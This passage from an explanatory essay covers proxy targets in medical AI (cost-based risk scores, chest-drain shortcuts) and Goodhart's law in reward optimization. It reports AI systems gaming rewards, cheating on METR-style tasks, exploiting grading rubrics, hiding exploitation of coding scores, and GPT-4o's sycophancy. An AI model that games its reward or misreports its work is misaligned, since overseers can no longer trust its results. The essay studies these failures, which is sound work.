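All these scores measure properties that people can see. Vendrow and colleagues kept only searches that someone could settle from the image alone, which excludes most questions about toxins, smell or storage. If tuna steaks look the same with and without histamine, a probe would be right about half the time in a balanced test, however many labelled steaks it was trained on. Storage sometimes leaves visible traces, such as slime from a warm plastic bag, but a mushroom can spend hours in a warm car before it looks any different. Some of what decides whether a meal is safe also happens after the forager takes the picture, such as how long the kitchen cooked the Montana morels.

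## How proxy targets are chosen in medicine and what the choice does

Hospitals and insurers record a lot about each patient, so the developer of a medical model can often choose among several targets. In a few cases, researchers have compared how different targets affect the same patients. The best-known comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and describe the models of that time, but developers still face much the same choice.

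### From a vague aim to a column in a database

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to offer places to the patients who will benefit most. No database records that benefit, because it is the difference between how a patient fares in the programme and how the same patient would have fared outside it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

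*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how health systems turn this aim into something a computer can predict. The health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most, so they use need in place of benefit. Health has many dimensions and no single number measures it, so developers then use the patient's medical costs in the following year in place of need. Data scientists use the term *problem formulation* for turning a vague concept into a variable that a particular dataset contains.

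Cost is an attractive target because insurers, who need it to pay bills, already record it for every patient they cover. Hospitals can agree on what an insurer paid even when they disagree about how sick a patient is. The industry had also settled on cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it scored them on how well they predicted cost. A developer who had chosen another target would probably have looked worse in that comparison, even if their tool picked more suitable patients. Species names appeal to developers of mushroom apps for much the same reasons.

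### An algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and label of a widely used commercial algorithm, which outside researchers rarely get to see. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm computed a risk score from each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. The manufacturer had left race out. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

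One way to check such a score for bias is to ask whether it is calibrated across groups, so that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E is the average. With cost as Y, the algorithm nearly passed. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

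Obermeyer and colleagues got a different result when they measured health instead of cost. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. So when a Black patient and a White patient have the same expected cost, the Black patient is usually sicker. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because they would still include this difference in spending. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work and childcare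 make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that mistrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive.

This is an example of *label bias*, an error that arises because the proxy relates to the needed property differently across groups or situations. (Tal uses the term more narrowly, for labels that record the target wrongly.)

To show how much the disparity mattered, the researchers simulated its removal. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a new algorithm could only estimate, and it never moved sicker White patients up from below the line. Ranking all patients by health would probably give a lower share.

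### What changing the label achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the label. For each label, the table shows what percentage of several outcomes the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
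| Total cost | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The three labels perform fairly similarly by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the top row and the bottom one. The patients found by predicting health account for less of the total spending, which an insurer might object to. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the health label does almost as well as the cost label on avoidable costs, with 18.2% against 18.7%.

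The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. In 2019 they were still working on a version for the commercial product.

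Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate doctors enrolled them, would have made that share 18.3%. Picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame, but the comparison is a reason not to rely on a human reviewer to make up for a poor target.

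The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, and the barriers that reduce spending on Black patients could also reduce the number of diagnoses in their records. If so, the true health gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

### How extra information can make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when a developer has to keep cost as the target, richer data can move the predictions further from need.

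Suppose two patients each cost $10,000 last year. One lives beside a hospital, which adds $4,000 a year in visits unrelated to how ill the patient is, so illness accounts for $6,000. The other lives two hours away, and illness accounts for the whole $10,000. If half of each illness clears up, next year the nearby patient will cost $7,000 ($3,000 for illness and $4,000 for living close), while the distant patient will cost $5,000.

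A model given only last year's costs predicts the average, $6,000, for both patients. If the developer adds distance to the hospital as an input, the model can predict both costs exactly, but it then ranks the nearby patient above the distant one, who is sicker.

Let Y\* be the need, Ŷ₁ the best prediction of the proxy from the original information, and Ŷ₂ the best prediction once the developer has added the new feature. The theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove can be written as

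E[(Ŷ₂ − Y\*)²] − E[(Ŷ₁ − Y\*)²] = V − 2C.

The left side is the change in average squared error in predicting need. V is how much the new feature spreads out the predictions for patients who previously looked identical, and C is the covariance between those predictions and need among the same patients. Since V can't be negative, the feature makes predictions of need worse whenever C is zero or negative. In the example, in thousands of dollars, the predictions of 7 and 5 give V = 1, and pairing them with needs of 3 and 5 gives C = −1, so the average squared error rises by 3, from 5 to 8.

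This suggests leaving a feature out if, among patients who are otherwise alike, it goes with a higher value of the proxy but lower need, or the reverse. Developers can check in their data how the feature relates to the proxy, but they usually have to assume how it relates to need, because they have no record of need. If the proxy differs from need only by random noise, C equals V and extra information helps.

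Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. One used 150 variables, and the other used 128, all about current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. For every size of programme they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 variables at once, the test doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

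### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

Cost misleads because it is a poor measure of need. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues call this *outcome measurement error*, one of five sources of what they term target variable bias. The other four arise only when the decision a model informs can change the outcome, as treating a patient can. They don't arise when a model identifies a mushroom, because naming the mushroom doesn't change its species.

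A hospital might train a model on past diagnoses to predict which patients would have a heart attack without extra care. Outcome measurement error occurs if a patient had a heart attack that no one diagnosed, so the record shows no heart attack.

An *intervention effect* occurs when extra care prevents a heart attack. The patient's record then looks like that of someone who was never in danger, so the model learns to give similar patients a low risk score. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the model then underestimates the risk of the people who respond best to treatment.

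*Selective labels* are outcomes observed only for people who received a particular decision. Guerdan and colleagues' examples come from bail hearings and child welfare, but labels taken from scans of the heart's arteries would have the same problem, because only patients whom a doctor sent for a scan would have one.

*Selection bias* makes this worse if past decisions depended on who the patient was. If doctors sent men for scans more readily than women with the same symptoms, the model would have few examples of women's arteries to learn from.

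*Confounding* occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. A doctor might enrol a patient in the programme because of a worrying heart tracing that is not in the model's data. Enrolled patients could then have more heart attacks than others with similar records, and the programme would appear to cause the extra heart attacks.

A proxy's error rates can also differ between patients who receive an intervention and those who do not. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the cost algorithm by comparing patients inside and outside the care programme. Among patients without high medical need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled and 37% of the rest. Among patients with high need, it failed to indicate that need for 13% of those enrolled and 39% of the rest.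 A likely reason is that enrolled patients receive closer supervision, which costs money whether or not they are very ill. If half the patients in each group had high need, cost would mark 76% of enrolled patients and 49% of the others as having high need. For all patients together, the two error rates were 37% and 38%, almost the same as for those outside the programme. Correcting for the proxy's average error would therefore be about right for patients outside the programme but far off for enrolled ones.

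### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Without treatment it can kill within hours, but a radiologist may not read the X-ray for a long time. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) therefore built a detector that could move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, described in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*. For this purpose, the detector needs to find pneumothoraces that nobody has treated yet.

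ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, has a label for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but not for whether it has been treated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist found a drain in 80% of the positive X-rays in the test set.

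They then tested a copy of a well-known detector, scoring it by the chance that it rates a random film with a pneumothorax above a random film without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain, and only 0.77 for those without, who are in most danger.

The detector appears to have used the drain as a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the same shortcut probably explains much of the difference in how well such detectors work for men and women. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains.

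Removing the shortcut would not fix the target. Even if a detector ignored drains and found every pneumothorax, four out of five patients it put at the front of the queue would already have had treatment, assuming the hospital's films resembled this test set.

An average score can hide this kind of failure. A hip-fracture detector in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably the ones doctors are most likely to need help with. Researchers often check for such gaps by comparing groups of patients, such as men and women. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that such comparisons can't reveal a failure linked to something nobody recorded.

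Newer models have similar trouble. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models that answer in words 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 films. MedGemma was the most accurate overall, at 69.8%, but found only 38% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu, at 62.0% overall, found 67%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 and gave fluent anatomical reasons for calling the lungs normal. A simple probe could still detect pneumothorax in these two models' internal features, so they had encoded the answer without reporting it. All five models are small by current standards, but a version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger still found only 4%.

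Because of the doubts about ChestX-ray14, Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on films where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The same two models again detected none of them. The outlines are better evidence that a pneumothorax is present, but this collection also lacks labels for chest drains. A high score on it would show that a model can find a pneumothorax, but not whether it finds the patients still waiting for treatment.

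### Cancer that will do harm

Cancer detectors for tissue samples learn from the verdicts of pathologists, who examine cells under a microscope. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argued that patients and doctors instead need to know whether the patient has what matters clinically, "a tumor destined to cause symptoms" (quoted in Healthcare IT News). Some abnormal cells meet the pathologist's definition of cancer but would never harm the patient. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to treatment that does only harm. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* reports Adamson and Welch's concern that fast, cheap software will encourage doctors to order more tests and so find more of these harmless cancers.

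Software would make diagnoses more consistent, but Adamson and Welch wrote that the diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth", according to Health Imaging.

Pathologists agree well on advanced disease and much less on early changes. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) describes a study of breast tissue in which agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for benign tissue with abnormal cells. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists were unanimous on 424 of 792 suspected melanomas, and they had particular trouble with early ones. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since one dissenter breaks it. Still, a dataset with a single verdict per sample would hide all of this disagreement.

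Adamson and Welch proposed using disagreement among pathologists as information. A panel would judge each sample, and the model would learn three categories: all the pathologists say cancer, all say no cancer, or they disagree. In a newspaper article, they added that patients with an early cancer should be more optimistic if the pathologists had disagreed. This is plausible, and with the extra category, doctors would know where caution about treatment might be reasonable.

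But the panel would still be judging appearance. Eight pathologists could agree on the diagnosis of a tumour that would never have caused symptoms, and it would be hard to prove them wrong, because surgeons usually remove such tumours and nobody learns how they would have developed. This is an extreme intervention effect. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* lists other ways to improve the standard for skin samples, including consensus meetings, expert second opinions and molecular tests, and concludes that it is unclear which would be best for training. Meetings and second opinions could make the labels more reliable without revealing any more about how a tumour would develop.

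### Knee pain

Knee pain is much easier to record, because a doctor can ask the patient. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by the damage visible on an X-ray, but patients with the same grade can differ greatly in how much their knees hurt. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, instead of the radiologist's grade. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite this study and Obermeyer's as evidence that using the true label when possible can reduce racial inequities and improve performance.

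A doctor can find out whether a knee hurts without an X-ray, and can use the model to judge whether something visible in the joint explains pain that the standard grade does not. If it does, the doctor has less reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

Reported pain is the wrong target for some purposes. People describe similar pain differently, and pain can come from outside the knee. A company testing a drug to slow cartilage loss might reasonably prefer the radiologist's grade, which would be a poor guide to who needs pain relief.

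### When a proxy is the only outcome available

Developers can reply that they have to train on something, and that often no record contains the property they need. Obermeyer and colleagues partly accept this defence. They call cost a reasonable target, since the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker patients cost more on average.

The strength of the defence depends on what other labels the developer could have used. It is strong for cancer, where treatment prevents anyone from observing what the tumour would have done. It is much weaker for the care programme, because the developer could have built the better label from diagnoses and test results already in the hospital's records. For the chest X-rays, the better label required a radiologist to look at the positive films again, which takes time but is feasible.

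What would happen without the model also matters. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that an organisation without a predictive tool usually relies on fixed rules and staff discretion. Those can also rest on proxies, which may be unwritten. A biased score could still be better than the rule it replaces, but the organisation would have to compare the two to know.

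Liu and colleagues add that even accurate predictions may not improve anyone's life. Their hospital examples are early-warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of these systems led doctors to treat more patients, and deaths fell after a hospital introduced one, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In an outside test, a widely used system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all hospital patients. Liu and colleagues want developers to judge such tools by what happens to patients once the tools are in use.

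The same concern applies to the care programme, even with a better label. Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit, and they assumed these were the sickest. A patient with several severe but stable conditions could rank near the top for need and gain little from another visit by a nurse, while someone less ill might avoid a hospital stay because a nurse noticed a mistake in their medication.

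## What happens when a system optimizes a proxy

A mushroom app does not change the mushrooms it classifies. In the earlier test set of 100 porcini, 15 are rotten no matter how accurately the model identifies the species, so the gap between the correct label and what the user needs to know stays the same.

The gap can grow once somebody gains from the label. Suppose a buyer at a market starts paying for anything the app calls porcini. Pickers who used to throw away their old specimens now have a reason to bring them, and 40 more rotten porcini arrive with the original 100. The app still names every mushroom correctly, but 55 of the 140, or 39%, are unfit to eat. (The gap between cost and need in the hospital programmes was probably of the fixed kind, since patients are unlikely to have run up bills to get a higher score.)

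The economist Charles Goodhart described this second situation in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. The popular version, known as *Goodhart's law*, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means something people aim for, not the variable a classifier predicts.)

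### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the collapse:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the score. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone gets very tall people, few of whom are the best players.
- Extremal: at extreme values, the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did in the ordinary range. A wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than its makers designed it for.
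- Causal: someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who raises the marks on a test hasn't taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure with aims of their own. In a story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The pickers at the market are an adversarial case. Regressional error is the most common type, because any inexact measure has it, but it is also the least harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out its effect when the score is the true quality plus an independent error. If both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the expected quality of an item with score x is

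x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, an item that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. A higher score still means a better item on average, so optimizing the score does no harm, although the chosen items will on average be worse than their scores suggest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. Optimization can become useless if, for example, one item in 10,000 has a huge error in its favour. The top scorer among a million items is then almost certainly one of those, and its score is very weak evidence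 of its quality.

### A proxy that counts one of two things

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when optimizing a proxy does more harm than leaving things alone. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources.

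A small invented case shows what happens. The company behind a mushroom app has ten units of staff time. It spends a units on naming species and b units on warnings about rot, so a + b can be at most 10. The value to foragers is

U = ln a + ln b,

which means that each extra unit of either kind of work adds less than the one before. At first a and b are both 3, and four units are idle. The managers then hand the planning to a system that they reward only for a.

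| Stage | a | b | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 2.20 |
| Idle time used up | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| Two units taken from warnings | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Almost no warnings left | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Fewer still | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first everybody gains, because the system uses time that nobody else wanted. After a reaches 7, the system can increase a only by taking from b. When a reaches 9, foragers are back where they started, and U then falls without limit as b approaches zero. The best plan gives 5 units each to a and b, for a value of 3.22, but nothing in the system's objective favors that plan. Managers can't detect the turning point by watching a, because a rises the whole time.

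Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimizing a proxy settles into a stable state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute to increase one that the proxy includes.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which U eventually falls below any given level. For example, every plan with an a above 9 is worth less than 2.20, so a system that pushes a past 9 ends up with a plan worth less than that. The same reasoning works for every other level. It requires that the feasible plans worth at least a given amount form a closed and bounded set, a condition called compactness, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

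They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy can include only two of these. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so a designer would probably leave well-being out. But in the example, all six possible pairs eventually lead to a loss.

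### How far the omitted attribute can fall

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. One objection concerns the floor, the lowest value that an omitted attribute can have. Suppose the law requires the app company to spend some minimum amount of time on warnings. The planning system then stops when it reaches that minimum:

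| Minimum b | Final a | Final U | Compared with the start (2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | Better |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | Same |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.56 | Worse |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 | Much worse |

Compactness holds in every row, but foragers lose only in the last two. The theorem shows that optimization is harmful if the floor is low enough, but not whether real floors are that low.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. Squeezing the values of U into the range between 0 and 1 doesn't change the ranking of the plans. The system would end up with the same plan, and foragers would still prefer the plan they started with, but compactness would no longer hold. Because compactness depends on the scale in this way, it can't be what makes the outcome bad.

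Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some omitted attribute above its minimum. When it holds, a system that drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum can't reach a best state. In the app example, this condition holds for any floor below 5. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimization then leads to a state worse than today's. In the example, this condition holds for any floor below 1.

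Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. But it is easier to check than compactness. A manager can ask whether things would be worse than today if nobody did any of the unmeasured work, however well the measured work went. Sometimes they wouldn't be. In the earlier example of a thousand baskets, a team that worked only on naming could have reduced the harm from 2,049 units to 50 by naming perfectly, provided that the share of spoiled mushrooms stayed at 5%.

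Neth suggests two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best state minus that of the state where the system ends up. *Actual proxy loss* uses the starting state instead of the best one. With a floor of 0.5, the ideal loss is 3.22 − 1.56 = 1.66, and the actual loss is 2.20 − 1.56 = 0.64. It would be worth giving up as much as 1.66 in utility to find out what foragers value and optimize that instead. With a floor of 2, the actual loss is negative because optimizing the proxy raised utility, but the ideal loss is still 0.45.

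All these results describe where optimization ends, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how fast it gets there. A company might replace its planning system long before the warnings disappear.

### The debate on proxy failure

Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues, who argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2024 that it is an inherent risk in many kinds of goal-oriented systems, including brains and institutions. In their account, a regulator whose goal is hard to convey gives other agents a simpler measure, which they learn to game. In one of their examples, the colonial government in Hanoi paid for rat tails, and people cut off the tails but let the rats go on breeding.

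Some commentators replied that many similar cases involve a goal that everyone understood. A tenant who agrees to weed the garden and stops after three weeds knows what the landlord wanted. More rules wouldn't help much, since each one creates another loophole, but the landlord could make clear that they both know what the request meant.

The same commentators pointed out that such a reminder has no effect on a machine that only optimizes a given function, because the intention behind the function plays no part in the optimization. This describes the planning system in the app example, but it fits current chatbots less well, since they can often explain what a user meant. Neth cites evidence that chatbots still exploit the way coding problems are scored and hide that they do so.

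### Evidence from reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are a proxy for what people want, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of continuing this training for too long.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because getting enough human judgments would have been expensive. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used most of them to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold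 score first rose and then fell.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it also held when they raised n to 60,000.

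Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, which many developers use as a safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early. The experiment can't show that people would have disliked the later answers, since the gold standard was a model. But simple regressional error wasn't the only problem, because it would have slowed the rise in the gold score without reversing it.

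More recent work addresses how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in their model, reveal nothing about any others. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so finding much better answers takes a great many more comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

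Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula implies that the divergence K should grow only as fast as log M. A developer who allows more gains nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar decline with a method now common for open-ended tasks. They trained models on medical questions, using a cheap language model to check each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it was well organised. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on separate questions and had a stronger language model, about 20 times as expensive, grade the same answers.

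Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The decline was modest, to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

The stronger judge could be wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that scored every answer too low by the same amount would lower the whole curve without changing its shape, but the judge's errors might change as the answers change. So they also examined the answers and the criteria that the weaker judge wrongly accepted, and found signs of repetitive, template-like responses. Scoring each step on a random subset of the criteria made the decline smaller, which supports their view that the models had been exploiting a fixed list of criteria.

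*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimization across several training methods and also when developers only select among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round brings less improvement. The survey overstates the results of Gao and colleagues by calling them proof of Goodhart's law, since some imperfect proxies never cause a decline.

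### Flattery and cheating

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. According to OpenAI, the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

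A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer when they read it, not whether the answer was good for them, which may become clear only weeks later, if ever. Neth treats sycophancy as a typical proxy failure for this reason. The episode is less clear-cut evidence than the experiments, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and thought the combination might have caused the problem. But it shows how hard the problem can be to detect with other proxies. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

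The score can also improve through imitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which a change to a model's instructions raised the score for its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. After the change, the model copied the expected wording but identified defects no more precisely than before.

Cheating on tests creates a similar difficulty in measuring what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each one. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes in half its attempts. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours. It completes 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, so its time horizon could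 be reported as either below or above eight hours.

Here the proxy is a pass from the scoring program, and the needed property is the ability to do the task. The higher figure includes tasks the model passed by cheating. The lower one may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. The two scoring rules give different results only because this model cheated, and rerunning the same test with more tasks wouldn't settle which rule to use.

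### When mild optimization is harmless

A proxy can be wrong in ways that don't matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one, however many answers are compared. Errors cause trouble only when they change the ranking, especially when they favour the kinds of answers that optimization is likely to find.

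Optimizing a proxy can also help for a while if the proxy counts something in short supply. In the app example, an extra unit of time on names is worth about 1/a, and an extra unit on warnings is worth about 1/b. Suppose the company had started with a = 2 and b = 8, where U is 2.77. Rewarding a would raise U to 3.22 at a = 5, and foragers would remain better off than at the start until a reached 8. But if the company had started with a = 7 and b = 3, with no idle time, the first increase in a would have lowered U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small improvements in the proxy are safe if the proxy consists of the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and if the system takes from the other attributes only what it needs.

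Staying close to familiar cases also helps. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the measure and the goal are still related in the way they were when somebody checked. Picking the best of four answers rarely turns up anything strange, but picking the best of 60,000 may well.

A nearly correct proxy is not necessarily safe to optimize hard. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe an example, illustrated here with invented numbers. A robot earns 100 each time it reaches a treasure and loses 1 for each step on the ladder leading to it. A round trip takes 102 steps, including one on the ladder, so the robot earns 99/102, or about 0.97 per step.

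Because the ladder leads to the treasure, the designer gives the robot a reward of 5 for being on it. A round trip now brings 105/102, or about 1.03, per step, while standing on the ladder brings 5. The robot that does best by this proxy stays on the ladder forever and loses 1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing a goal with the steps towards it can cause this kind of failure if the goal is very valuable and takes long enough to reach.

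Van Roy describes a program that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and people presumably preferred clips in which the character was getting closer to the key. The program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

One could stop optimizing as soon as things get worse, which Neth calls "chill optimization". This doesn't require anyone to measure exactly what people value, but somebody has to notice the decline. The market buyer would hear about upset stomachs the same evening and could stop paying for porcini based only on the label. Cadmium in pavement mushrooms builds up over years without making anyone feel ill after a meal, so a buyer who rewarded pickers for bringing more of them could do harm for a long time before anybody complained.

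## Teaching a property when people can label only its appearance

Suppose a mushroom app learns from an adviser's verdicts, "fit to eat" or "unfit", instead of from species names. If the adviser doesn't cut the mushrooms open, each label records a judgment based only on the outside, so a porcini with a flawless cap gets the label "fit to eat" even if it is full of larvae.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, study a harder form of this problem. They expect people will increasingly have to judge plans and work they can't fully check. A model trained on those judgments might learn the property people had in mind or what makes people approve, and the labels may not show which.

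### What a pressed button identifies

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the AI supplies its own objects.

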